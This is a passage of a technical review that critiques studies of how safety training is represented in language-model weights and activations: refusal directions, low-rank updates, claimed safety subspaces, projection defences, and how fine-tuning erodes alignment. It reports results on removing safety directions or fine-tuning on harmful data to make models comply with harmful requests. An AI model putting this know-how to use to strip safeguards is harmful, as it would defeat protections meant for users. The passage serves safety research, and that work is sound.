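Nakamura also applied the template-matched measure to contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English versus French and questions versus statements. In Llama and Gemma, these contrasts had effective ranks of roughly 31 to 37. The change on harmful prompts is about two to three times more concentrated, but all of these ranks are tiny compared with the thousands of available dimensions, so a low rank is not specific to safety training.

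A low-rank change can also come from a complex computation, because the measurement applies to activations, which are a layer's outputs. A model could use many layers and interacting components to compute whether a request is harmful, then represent the result along one direction. The change in its activations would be low-rank, but "shallow" would be a poor description of the computation that produced it.

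Intervention tests have found that directions can rank differently by variance than by effect on behaviour, so a direction's share of the energy is not enough to show how important it is.

Weight updates lack specificity in the same way. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on several kinds of text, with the same number of training tokens for each. The table gives three counts as fractions of the highest possible rank.

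| Training data | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Effective rank at 90% | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia articles with scrambled word order | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 |
| None (random noise) | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 |

Like the example with singular values of 10 and 1, the updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The instruction update has 97% of full rank by the first count, only 2% below noise, but its stable rank is 78% below noise. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could conclude that the update was diffuse or highly concentrated.

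Instruction training looks almost the same as training on Wikipedia or code, whichever count one uses. Scrambled text, which contains little to learn beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update, and Altaf has no explanation for this. The update from preference training was not distinctive either. When Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the DPO examples, the model learned no overall preference, yet the update's stable rank was 0.055, compared with 0.053 for the real preferences.

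These runs used a small model and general instructions, so they do not test refusal training directly, but they show that a concentrated update needs a matched control before it can count as evidence about alignment. The difference between two models can be concentrated even when neither descends from the other. Altaf found that two released OLMo 2 checkpoints that were not parent and child differed by a matrix with a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of a genuine update between related checkpoints.

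Altaf also tested an argument from *Timber* (2025). Wu, Yang and colleagues found that post-training barely changed the entropy version of effective rank for a model's full weight matrices, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed this measure by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5%, but cut the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A nearly unchanged effective rank therefore cannot show that a change is superficial.

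### Refusal wording and concentration

The wording of the training examples may explain some of refusal's concentration in a few directions. Models often learn to refuse with the same few openings, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, predicted the effect of this repetition and tested the prediction on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model.

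At the model's last layer, each possible next token has its own output vector. To make a refusal's first token more likely, training pushes the activation towards that token's vector and away from the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their current predicted probabilities. If every refusal begins with the same token, all the examples share the push towards that token's vector, but if the openings vary, the examples push in different directions.

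A simple formula describes the variety of the openings. Give each training example a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. With $N$ examples, of which $c_k$ begin with token $k$, the singular values of this matrix are the numbers $\sqrt{c_k}$, so its stable rank is

$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

This is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 4 if 40 refusals are divided equally among four first tokens. The formula describes the training targets, but the effect on activations depends on the rest of the network. Labunets therefore fine-tuned the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions using sets of refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions.

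The matrix contained the activations on refused prompts minus the average activation on harmless prompts. Its stable rank rose with the number of openings, most clearly in the middle and later layers, and erasing a single refusal direction became less effective. The questions did not change, so the wording of the answers probably caused these effects.

The matrix was not centred, so a stable rank near 1 mainly reflects a large average shift, as in Nakamura's template-matched results. Labunets found values of about 1 to 3 in the released model. Nakamura's measurements may reflect the same effect, because they were taken at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer. If refusals open the same way, the activations there would tend to align even if the refusals differed later. Repeating Nakamura's comparison at later tokens would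 test this.

Labunets studied one small model with small sets of English prompts, and computed the training gradients from the first token alone. No one has tested whether varied wording would spread refusal across more directions in a much larger model trained on many kinds of data at once.

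## Does safety occupy its own subspace of the weights?

Safety has its own subspace if a small set of directions carries the model's safe behaviour and the model's other abilities do not use those directions. Most of the published evidence shows only that some directions carry safe behaviour.

### The case for a separate subspace

The idea owes much to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They ran Llama 2 Chat on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, and recorded the outputs of each weight matrix $W$. A singular value decomposition gave the strongest output directions for each kind of text. Let $P_s$ project onto the safety directions and $P_u$ onto the utility directions. Wei and colleagues then removed

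$$(I - P_u)\,P_s\,W,$$

the part of the safety directions that lies outside the utility directions.

In the 7B model, Wei and colleagues removed the top 6 safety directions in this way while protecting the top 96 utility directions. The model then complied with 71% of harmful requests, and its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed at 58%. This is good evidence that some of what safety depends on lies outside the main utility directions. But the factor $I - P_u$ makes the removed component orthogonal to the protected directions by construction, so that orthogonality is not a finding. When they removed the single strongest safety direction without that factor, accuracy fell to 38%, so the ordinary tasks also depended on that direction.

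They also measured the overlap before separating the two. For individual weights, they used the Jaccard index (the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union) on the top 5% of weights for each behaviour. For directions, they used the mean squared cosine overlap between 100-dimensional subspaces. Both measures were lower in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers. Wei and colleagues don't report chance levels, but these can be calculated as 0.026 for the Jaccard index and 0.024 for the subspace overlap in a 4,096-dimensional output space. Two of the three MLP matrices in each layer have 11,008 outputs, which lowers the chance subspace overlap to 0.009, so a little of the difference between layer types could come from dimension.

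Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, two defences for fine-tuning with adapters, use this idea to constrain updates. As Ponkshe and colleagues describe them, Safe LoRA projects a fine-tuning update onto the alignment update (the aligned model minus the base model) when the similarity between the two falls below a threshold, and SaLoRA confines updates to directions orthogonal to existing safety features. Safe LoRA's projection keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment directions, which assumes that movement there is safe. However, an update that exactly reversed alignment would also lie in the span of those directions, so projecting it would leave it unchanged.

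In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's total change since the base model lies in the top $k$ directions of the alignment update. They express this as a ratio, the square root of the fraction of energy captured. They aligned Llama 2 7B with four amounts of preference data, then fine-tuned each version on mathematics problems. The ratio fell in all four, and fell less in the models that stayed safer. They conclude that fine-tuning degrades safety by counteracting the alignment update's top directions.

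Dilution could produce the same pattern. No other $k$ directions capture more of the alignment update than its own top $k$, so adding almost any unrelated update lowers the share they capture. Suppose the top ten directions hold 20% of the alignment update's energy. Adding a random update of equal size in 4,096 dimensions would lower the ratio to 0.71 of its original value, even though the random update doesn't counteract the alignment update. If the alignment update were twice as large as the random one, the ratio would fall only to 0.90. More alignment data may have produced a larger update, which would explain why the models trained on more of it kept a higher ratio.

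The intervention in *LoX* is more convincing. Perin and colleagues found that the top six directions of each matrix's alignment update were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety to within one percentage point. They then amplified those directions by adding another 1.25 times that part of the update. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, attacks succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 52% without the amplification. After fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples, the rate was 9% instead of 63%. Accuracy after mathematics training barely changed, at 36.5% instead of 37.1%. So a few directions can account for much of a model's safety, and strengthening them need not stop the model from learning something new. These results don't show that mathematics training avoids those directions.

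In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the safety subspace in the strongest terms, as stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general capabilities. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 500 harmful examples and reversed the resulting update to get a "safety vector". They then projected this vector onto the main directions of the aligned model's activations on 128 harmful requests and refusals, and added the result to models that had lost their safety. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. Adding the projected vector raised this to 100%, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task, classifying news articles, fell from 86% to 85%.

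A second experiment bears more directly on isolation. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreak examples and compared the whole update with its projection:

| Model | Refusals on AdvBench | BBH (reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.87 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 69.1 |
| With the whole update | 0.98 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 69.1 |
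| With the projected update | 0.98 | 68.5 | 81.9 | 69.2 |

The projection kept the gain in safety and removed the damage. However, knowledge scores did not fall even when the whole update was applied, so the damage may have been a change in the form of the answers, such as refusing too often or ignoring the requested format. Refusal is easier to separate from a bad formatting habit than from reasoning. The description "stable and isolated" is also not based on any measurement of angles between subspaces. Testing stability would require comparing the safety subspace before and after fine-tuning, and testing isolation would require comparing it with a subspace for some other capability.

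| Work | Measure | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Jaccard index; mean squared cosine overlap | Safety regions and utility regions |
| Safe LoRA | Similarity, with a threshold | A fine-tuning update and the alignment update |
| SaLoRA | None; it imposes orthogonality | New updates and existing safety features |
| Perin and colleagues | Square root of energy captured | The model's total change and the alignment update's top directions |
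| Zhou and colleagues | Entropy of singular values, to choose the rank | No second subspace |

### Projecting later updates onto the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether such subspaces are specific to safety. They used base and aligned versions of five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems (the useful update) and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset (the harmful update). They measured usefulness as accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. To measure harmfulness, they had another model score answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

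They then projected each update onto the top $k$ directions of the alignment update, added the projected part back to the aligned model, and tested the resulting model. As controls, they used $k$ directions picked at random from the alignment update's full set of singular vectors, and the directions of a random matrix.

The energy captured rose linearly with $k$ in the same way for the alignment directions and both controls, but the effects on behaviour differed. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of that update in the top quarter of the alignment directions gave 2.34, while a random quarter gave 1.91. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same tendency for mathematics, and concluded that the alignment directions amplify both useful and harmful training. On this view, any change in these directions has a large effect.

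"Alike" may be too strong. The table below, newly calculated from their published scores, gives the share of each update's effect that remained when only a quarter of the directions were kept, where 0% is the aligned model's score and 100% is the fully fine-tuned model's.

| Model | Harmful effect, alignment directions | Harmful effect, random directions | Useful effect, alignment directions | Useful effect, random directions |
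|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 19% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | 4% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

In every model, the alignment directions had a larger advantage over random ones for harmful training (about 24 percentage points on average) than for mathematics (about 9). That would fit a partial separation, in which the alignment directions matter for all training but matter more for training that undoes safety.

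The evidence for this is weak, though. Mathematics training raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by only 7 points, so one point of rounding changes its entry by 14%. The procedure also loses effects it should keep. With a random 99% of the directions, Qwen2.5 7B retained only 55% of the harmful effect, although almost all of the update remained. Noise in the scoring, or weights the projection left out, must account for some of this loss.

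Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. They removed the alignment directions from the resulting update to see whether this would reduce harmfulness but preserve mathematical performance. According to their text, both fell together. The published tables are harder to interpret because their captions describe keeping the alignment directions rather than removing them. For Llama 2 7B, the tables also list identical harmfulness scores for the alignment directions and the random matrix at all five subspace sizes. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places five times, so this may be a copying error.

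Several checks support the wider conclusion. General knowledge scores stayed steady under projection in the two Qwen models tested, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 3% to 6%, so broken or overcautious models do not explain the results. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B did not separate safety from mathematics at any of the ten layers tested. A Llama 3.2 1B model safety-tuned with DPO gave similar results.

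The update from tuning on safe responses alone was less useful for isolating safety, because that tuning did not make the model very safe. The tuned Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version.

### Overlap between the updates

The projection experiments cover only subspaces taken from the alignment and safety-tuning updates. To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates in pairs, using the mean squared cosine overlap. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training both affect safety, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly if a safety subspace exists.

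The overlap between harmful training and either kind of safety training was never the highest, at any layer or in any model. Every pair of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the strongest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. With the safety-tuned models, the strongest was between the useful and safety-tuning updates.

#### Why energy looked like chance and overlap did not

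The updates' overlap with the alignment directions was above chance, but the straight line for energy captured suggests that they line up no better than chance. Both measures average the same quantity. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th output direction of a fine-tuning update, and let $a_i = \|P u_i\|^2$ be the share of its squared length that lies inside the alignment subspace. When the update's subspace is the smaller one, the overlap is the unweighted average of $a_i$ over the directions kept. Energy captured is the average of $a_i$ over all directions, weighted by $\sigma_i^2$.

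Weighting cannot explain the disagreement by itself. It gives the strongest directions more influence, so if those directions overlap with a given alignment subspace more than chance at every cut-off, the energy captured must also exceed chance. But the excess can be too small to see. In the instruction-tuning update that Altaf measured, the stable rank was almost 10% of its maximum. At that ratio, the ten strongest directions of a 4,096-dimensional matrix would hold at most 2.5% of the energy.

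Suppose, then, that the ten strongest directions of a fine-tuning update hold 2.5% of its energy and span exactly the same subspace as the alignment update's top ten, and that everything else is random. The overlap at ten directions would be 1, compared with a chance level of 0.002. Energy captured would look like this:

| Alignment directions kept | Energy captured | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
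| 10 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 40 (1% of the maximum) | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 (25%) | 26.7% | 25% |
| 2,048 (50%) | 51.1% | 50% |

On a graph that runs from 0% to 100%, these points would look like a straight line. Ponkshe and colleagues tabulate results at 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the directions, and only the 1% result could reveal much about the strongest directions. Their two findings are therefore compatible, and the straight line is poor evidence that the strongest directions are unrelated. Dividing the energy captured by its chance level at small $k$ would show whether they are.

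#### Why the ranking of pairs may mislead

The energy threshold could have produced part of the ranking, because an update that needs more directions to reach it raises the chance overlap of every pair that includes that update. Suppose the useful update needs 2,000 of 4,096 directions and the harmful and alignment updates need 1,000 each. Chance alone would then give an overlap of 0.49 for both pairs that include the useful update, and 0.24 for the harmful and alignment pair. The harmful and alignment pair would never have the highest raw overlap, which matches the published results. Ponkshe and colleagues plot a chance baseline, but they appear to rank the pairs by raw overlap. No study seems to have ranked the pairs after subtracting each pair's chance level.

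The training runs also differed in ways unrelated to safety. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size, whereas Meta or Alibaba produced the alignment update with a much longer and different process. The shared setup could raise the overlap between the useful and harmful updates. This is a weaker explanation for the safety-tuned models, since Ponkshe and colleagues trained all three of those updates themselves. For those models, the length of training may matter more. The mathematics run took about 625 steps and the harmful run about 125, calculated from their settings, so the harmful update's directions are probably noisier. That noise would lower the maximum possible overlap between the harmful update and any other. A repeat run on different data could measure this limit.

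One comparison does favour Ponkshe and colleagues. The safety-tuning data and the harmful data both came from BeaverTails, which should have made those two updates more alike, so the low overlap between them is more surprising.

Because the overlap averages squared cosines across directions, it can hide a single shared direction. If the harmful and alignment updates shared one direction exactly and nothing else, their overlap at 100 directions would be 0.01. If the useful and harmful updates shared no direction but every squared cosine between them was 0.05, their overlap would be 0.05, and they would rank higher. Sweeping the threshold, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, reveals the shared direction if it is one of the strongest in both updates, because it would stand out at low thresholds. The sweep would miss a weaker shared direction, but the smallest principal angle would reveal it. That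 angle would be 0°, compared with about 72° for two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space.

### A subspace has no sign

Changing the sign of an update reverses its effect on the weights but leaves its subspace alone:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad -\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i (-u_i) v_i^\top.$$

The directions $u_i$ and $-u_i$ span the same line, so $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ have an overlap of 1. Ponkshe and colleagues compare fine-tuning with the negated alignment update, which they treat as a harmful update, but the minus sign doesn't change any of their overlaps. Harmful training that perfectly undid alignment would therefore have the same overlap as training that perfectly repeated it.

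Their prediction survives this, because two updates that push in opposite directions along the same lines should still overlap strongly. But the positive results become harder to interpret. A high overlap between mathematics training and safety tuning could mean that the two reinforce each other, that mathematics training erodes safety, or that they do each in different directions. A signed measure can distinguish these cases. The simplest is the cosine between the two updates treated as long lists of numbers,

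$$\frac{\langle \Delta_1, \Delta_2\rangle}{\|\Delta_1\|_F\,\|\Delta_2\|_F},$$

where $\langle \Delta_1, \Delta_2\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is $-1$ when one update reverses the other.

Because it uses only the output directions, the overlap also leaves out half of each matrix. Consider two hypothetical updates,

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}} = u\,v_h^\top, \qquad \Delta_{\text{maths}} = u\,v_m^\top,$$

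where $v_h$ is an input direction active only on harmful requests and $v_m$ is one active only on mathematics. Their output subspaces are identical and their input subspaces are orthogonal. Removing the safety update's output direction would delete the mathematics update completely, which looks like total entanglement. Yet the mathematics update never changes what the layer does with a harmful request.

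High overlap on the output side is stronger evidence against defences that filter an update's outputs, as the projections of Ponkshe and colleagues do, than against defences that restrict which inputs an update can respond to. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* restricts inputs, so high output-side overlap does not show that its defence must fail.

Those projections tested how changing the model affects its behaviour, which no overlap can measure. Two subspaces that captured equal energy had unequal effects. The results also explain how *LoX* can work even if safety has no subspace of its own, because the directions that support safety can support other behaviour too. Perin and colleagues made models safer by strengthening the alignment update itself, while Ponkshe and colleagues projected *other* updates onto the alignment directions and found that those directions could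 also support mathematics and harmful behaviour.

### The activation experiment

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the overlap test on activations to check whether harmful prompts use distinct directions even though weight updates do not. They compared competition mathematics problems with two sets of harmful text, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, in each aligned model and in two fine-tuned versions of it. If harmful content had its own subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with mathematics. They did in some cases, but in others mathematics and harmful text overlapped more than the two harmful sets did. The main results average over layers between 65% and 90% of the model's depth. Further tests on smaller Qwen models, with all layers, earlier tokens and a different set of harmless prompts, showed the same pattern.

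The test assumes that two harmful datasets should look alike, but BeaverTails consists of questions and ToxiGen of statements about social groups. This difference in form could easily outweigh the harmful content they share.

A larger problem is that comparing subspaces can miss a difference between averages. Suppose activations on harmful prompts cluster around $c + r$ and those on harmless prompts around $c - r$, where $c$ is a large component common to all text and $r$ is orthogonal to $c$ and a fifth as long. If the clusters are tight, a classifier could separate them perfectly along $r$. But without centring, the strongest direction of each cluster is close to the direction of its average. The two averages are only 23° apart, so the overlap between the one-dimensional subspaces would be 0.85.

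The refusal direction is this kind of difference between averages. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist and that changing them can control refusal in a particular model. They object to concluding from this that safety occupies a subspace that nothing else uses and that survives further training. The activation results are consistent with that objection but add little support, because we would expect high overlap whether or not safety has a direction of its own.

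### Overlap can change during training

Most of these measurements treat the safety subspace as fixed. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out orthogonal to that subspace and still end up damaging safety. They define the subspace with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small move in each direction of weight space changes the model's output probabilities. The subspace contains the few directions with the largest effect on safe responses.

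A two-weight example shows the mechanism. Let $y$ be the safety-sensitive direction and $x$ an ordinary one, and let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(x, y) = -x - \gamma xy.$$

At the starting point, $x = y = 0$, the loss falls only along $x$, so the first step is exactly orthogonal to the safety direction. But once $x$ has grown, the term $\gamma xy$ makes it worthwhile to increase $y$ too. After a short training time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx \gamma t^2/2$. If moving along $y$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$ in safety, the cost is

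$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Early in training, safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold: safety is sensitive to only a few directions, the initial gradient is nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. The damage they call inevitable is so only under the third condition, and they say that measuring this curvature requires a second-order calculation that still takes too much compute for models of this size.

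The argument is a good reason not to trust an overlap computed only from the first gradient. It is a weaker objection to the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared complete updates, after any bending had occurred. It also does not rule out every projection defence. In the example, removing the $y$ component at each step would keep $y$ at zero. Such a defence fails only if the sensitive subspace rotates and the projection does not follow it. Springer and colleagues expect this to happen.

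Their experiments test the sensitive subspace more than the bending. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found a few large eigenvalues. If each answer contributes one gradient, an estimate from 100 answers cannot have a rank above 100, so some of that concentration was unavoidable. They then scored complete updates from seven datasets, using

$$\text{Overlap Score} = \delta^\top F\, \delta,$$

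where $\delta$ is the update to a weight matrix, compressed by a random projection, and $F$ is the estimated Fisher matrix. With full fine-tuning of two small models, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions picked for their harmful effect. With LoRA, the score did not track harm clearly.

The Overlap Score accounts for how sensitive each direction is, which the mean squared cosine overlap ignores. But it also quadruples when an update doubles in size, so it is not a subspace overlap, despite its name. A dataset could therefore score highly because it changed the weights a lot, even if its update points no more towards safety than another dataset's. Dividing the score by $\|\delta\|^2$ would remove the effect of size.

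In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a related limit for fine-tuning on a few examples. They measure the smallest effect that a unit-length change to the weights could have on other inputs, over all the directions available to the fine-tuning. If even the direction with the least effect changes the model's answers elsewhere, side effects are unavoidable. This is a worst-case measure, like the largest principal angle, and the guarantee of side effects weakens as the number of examples grows. In small synthetic models, penalizing changes to the weights made those changes smaller, but large side effects remained where the overlap was high, so a small update does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

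*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that later training tends to move a model back towards whatever the longest early phase of training produced. It defines a "reversion direction" from the model's training history and measures the cosine between this direction and the drift in the model's activations during harmless fine-tuning. The cosine was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after 20. A cosine of 0.65 means about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along this one direction. Because the cosine has a sign, it can distinguish movement back from movement further forward, which a subspace overlap cannot.

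All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but that threshold is easy to exceed with activations. Blocking movement along the reversion direction provides better evidence. It lowered harmful responses from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. By step 100, however, the block had also pushed the activations somewhat in the opposite direction (cosine $-0.21$), which may account for some of the gain in safety. The study does not present the direction as the only one that matters for safety.

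## Does fine-tuning leave the model's main directions in place?

Fine-tuning usually leaves the model's main directions in place, but mainly because it changes the weights only slightly. Ponkshe and colleagues compared one update with another. Many other studies compare a weight matrix before and after training, often using the same formula, and also call the result subspace similarity. A pair of training runs can score near 1 on one comparison and near 0 on the other.

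### Old against new, and update against update

Take a small weight matrix and two hypothetical updates to it:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each update turns the main output direction of $W$ by less than 0.8°, so the overlap between the old and new directions is above 0.999 in both cases. But the output directions of the two updates are at right angles, so their overlap is 0.

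The 2021 *LoRA* paper used the mean squared cosine overlap mostly to compare updates with each other. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 for the same GPT-3 weight matrix shared their strongest direction fairly well, with an overlap above 0.5, but shared little else. The updates also overlapped little with the weights' main directions, and mostly strengthened directions that were already present but weak. Later papers use the measure to compare weights before and after fine-tuning, where 0.5 would be a very low score.

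### How far a small update can turn a matrix

A theorem that Wedin proved in 1972, extending earlier work by Davis and Kahan on eigenvectors, limits how far the top $k$ directions can move. Let $\|\Delta\|$ be the largest singular value of the update, and let $g = \sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$ be the gap between the last singular value kept and the next one. If $g$ is more than twice $\|\Delta\|$, then

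$$\sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta\|}{g - \|\Delta\|}.$$

The proof is short. Let $U_1$ and $V_1$ hold the old top $k$ singular vectors, and let $U_2'$ and $V_2'$ hold the new matrix's remaining ones. Since $\Delta = W' - W$,

$$U_2'^\top \Delta V_1 = \Sigma_2' V_2'^\top V_1 - U_2'^\top U_1 \Sigma_1.$$

The sizes of $U_2'^\top U_1$ and $V_2'^\top V_1$ are the sines of the largest angles on the output and input sides. If $s$ is the larger of the two, the equation and its counterpart for the other side give $\sigma_k s \le \|\Delta\| + \sigma_{k+1}' s$. The new singular value $\sigma_{k+1}'$ is at most $\sigma_{k+1} + \|\Delta\|$. Substituting this and rearranging gives the bound.

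For an update of size 0.1 and a gap of 5, the bound is $0.1/4.9 = 0.020$, or 1.2°. This bound holds however the update changes the model's behaviour. For example, it is the same for an update that makes the model refuse harmful requests and for that update with its sign reversed. If activations on harmful requests have a component of length 100 along the update's input direction, the layer's output shifts by 10, even though no main direction has moved by more than 1.2°.

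When the gap is small, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose two neighbouring singular values are 1.01 and 1.00, and an update of size 0.02 raises the smaller one to 1.02. The two directions swap places in the ranking, so the vector at each of those two ranks appears to turn by 90°. The subspace of kept directions changes only if the cut-off falls between the two. In that case, with 100 directions kept, the largest angle becomes 90° but the overlap falls only to 0.99.

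A weight matrix with thousands of singular values has many that are nearly equal. A small update mainly mixes the directions close to the cut-off, so the overlap between the old and new subspaces usually stays high, while the largest angle between them can take almost any value. A high overlap therefore mostly shows that the update was small. The natural baseline is a random update of the same size, because almost any small update gives a higher overlap than random subspaces do.

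### Nearly unchanged subspaces in CERSA

In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) present a fine-tuning method that saves memory by keeping only the main directions of each weight matrix. To justify it, they fully fine-tuned ViT-Large, an image model, on eight classification datasets and compared its attention matrices before and after, finding an overlap of 99.55% to 99.96%. They take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning leaves the main subspaces nearly unchanged.

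The evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning leaves the model's main directions in place, but not that little else changed. Ge and colleagues also measured forgetting on four of the same datasets, as the relative loss of accuracy on the other three after training on one. Full fine-tuning caused an average loss of 17.8%, even though the overlap for all four was above 99.5%.

One direction can also change substantially when the overlap is 99.55%. Ge and colleagues test a uniform subspace size of 287 dimensions as an alternative to a 90% energy threshold. At that size, the squared sines of the angles between the two subspaces would add up to 1.3. Every direction could have turned by about 4°, or one could have turned by 90° and the others hardly at all.

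The CERSA method itself provides better evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without changing its subspaces. CERSA replaces a weight matrix with $U S V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the original main directions, and trains only the small matrix $S$. As long as $S$ stays invertible, training leaves the subspaces unchanged, so the overlap is exactly 1. The model learned all eight tasks, with an average accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 90.2% for full fine-tuning.

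The strongest directions were not essential for learning, either. Across three datasets, training the stronger retained directions gave an average accuracy of 90.1%, and training an equal number of weaker ones gave 89.1%.

### Rotated singular vectors and forgetting

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) and its earlier draft, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, attribute forgetting to rotation. Both study a card game in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. A second test counts them as 11, 12 and 13 to check whether the model can apply its arithmetic to a new rule.

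In the draft, Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0% as training continued, and rose to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed, so both versions attribute the drop in accuracy and the recovery to rotations of the singular vectors.

#### What the plotted angles measure

Both versions describe keeping all the singular vectors, so the angles measure how far a matrix's entire row or column space has turned and don't specifically measure changes in its main directions. For a square matrix of full rank, every angle would be zero, but the matrices they plot are not square. According to the draft's appendix, the key matrix in an attention layer has 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs. Its 1,024 left singular vectors span the whole output space, so those angles must be zero, but its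 1,024 right singular vectors span only 1,024 of the 4,096 input dimensions, so those angles can be non-zero. The up-projection matrix in an MLP layer has 14,336 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so only its output side can give non-zero angles.

The reported angles start at 25° to 30° and rise smoothly to 90°, with nearly identical curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The formula for random subspaces gives angles from 30° to 90° for two unrelated 1,024-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, and from 25° to 90° for 4,096 dimensions out of 14,336. The published curves therefore look like comparisons between unrelated matrices. Jin and colleagues leave open why the two curves coincide, but if the matrices were unrelated, the dimensions alone would determine both. Mismatched layers or checkpoints could be the cause, though this is a guess.

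A separate table in the later version gives much smaller rotations. After supervised fine-tuning, the right singular subspaces had rotated by less than 1° at every size up to 384 directions, and by 13.9° at 512. A small gap between singular values near 512 could explain the jump. These rotations are far more plausible for ordinary fine-tuning. They also show that an angle is a poor guide to behaviour, since accuracy under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 4.7% in the corresponding training runs.

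#### What restoring the vectors tests

Jin and colleagues also put the singular values from an earlier checkpoint into the fine-tuned model, which had almost no effect. Putting back the earlier singular vectors while keeping the new singular values changed accuracy much more.

This difference follows almost automatically from the small change in singular values. With the old vectors and the new values, the matrix differs from the old one by

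$$U_{\text{old}}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\,V_{\text{old}}^\top - W_{\text{old}} = U_{\text{old}}\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{old}})\,V_{\text{old}}^\top.$$

The size of this difference is the largest change in any singular value, which was about 0.005 in the plotted matrices. Restoring the vectors therefore nearly restores the old matrix, and restoring the values leaves the new one nearly unchanged. The experiment confirms that the training changes matter, but it cannot show that rotation matters more than some other kind of change.

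Almost any small update $\Delta$ rotates a matrix's singular vectors more than it changes its singular values. To a first approximation, singular value $i$ changes by $u_i^\top \Delta v_i$. In the basis of the singular vectors, these are the diagonal entries of the update, and the off-diagonal entries produce the rotations. A random update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 0.02% of its squared Frobenius norm on the diagonal.

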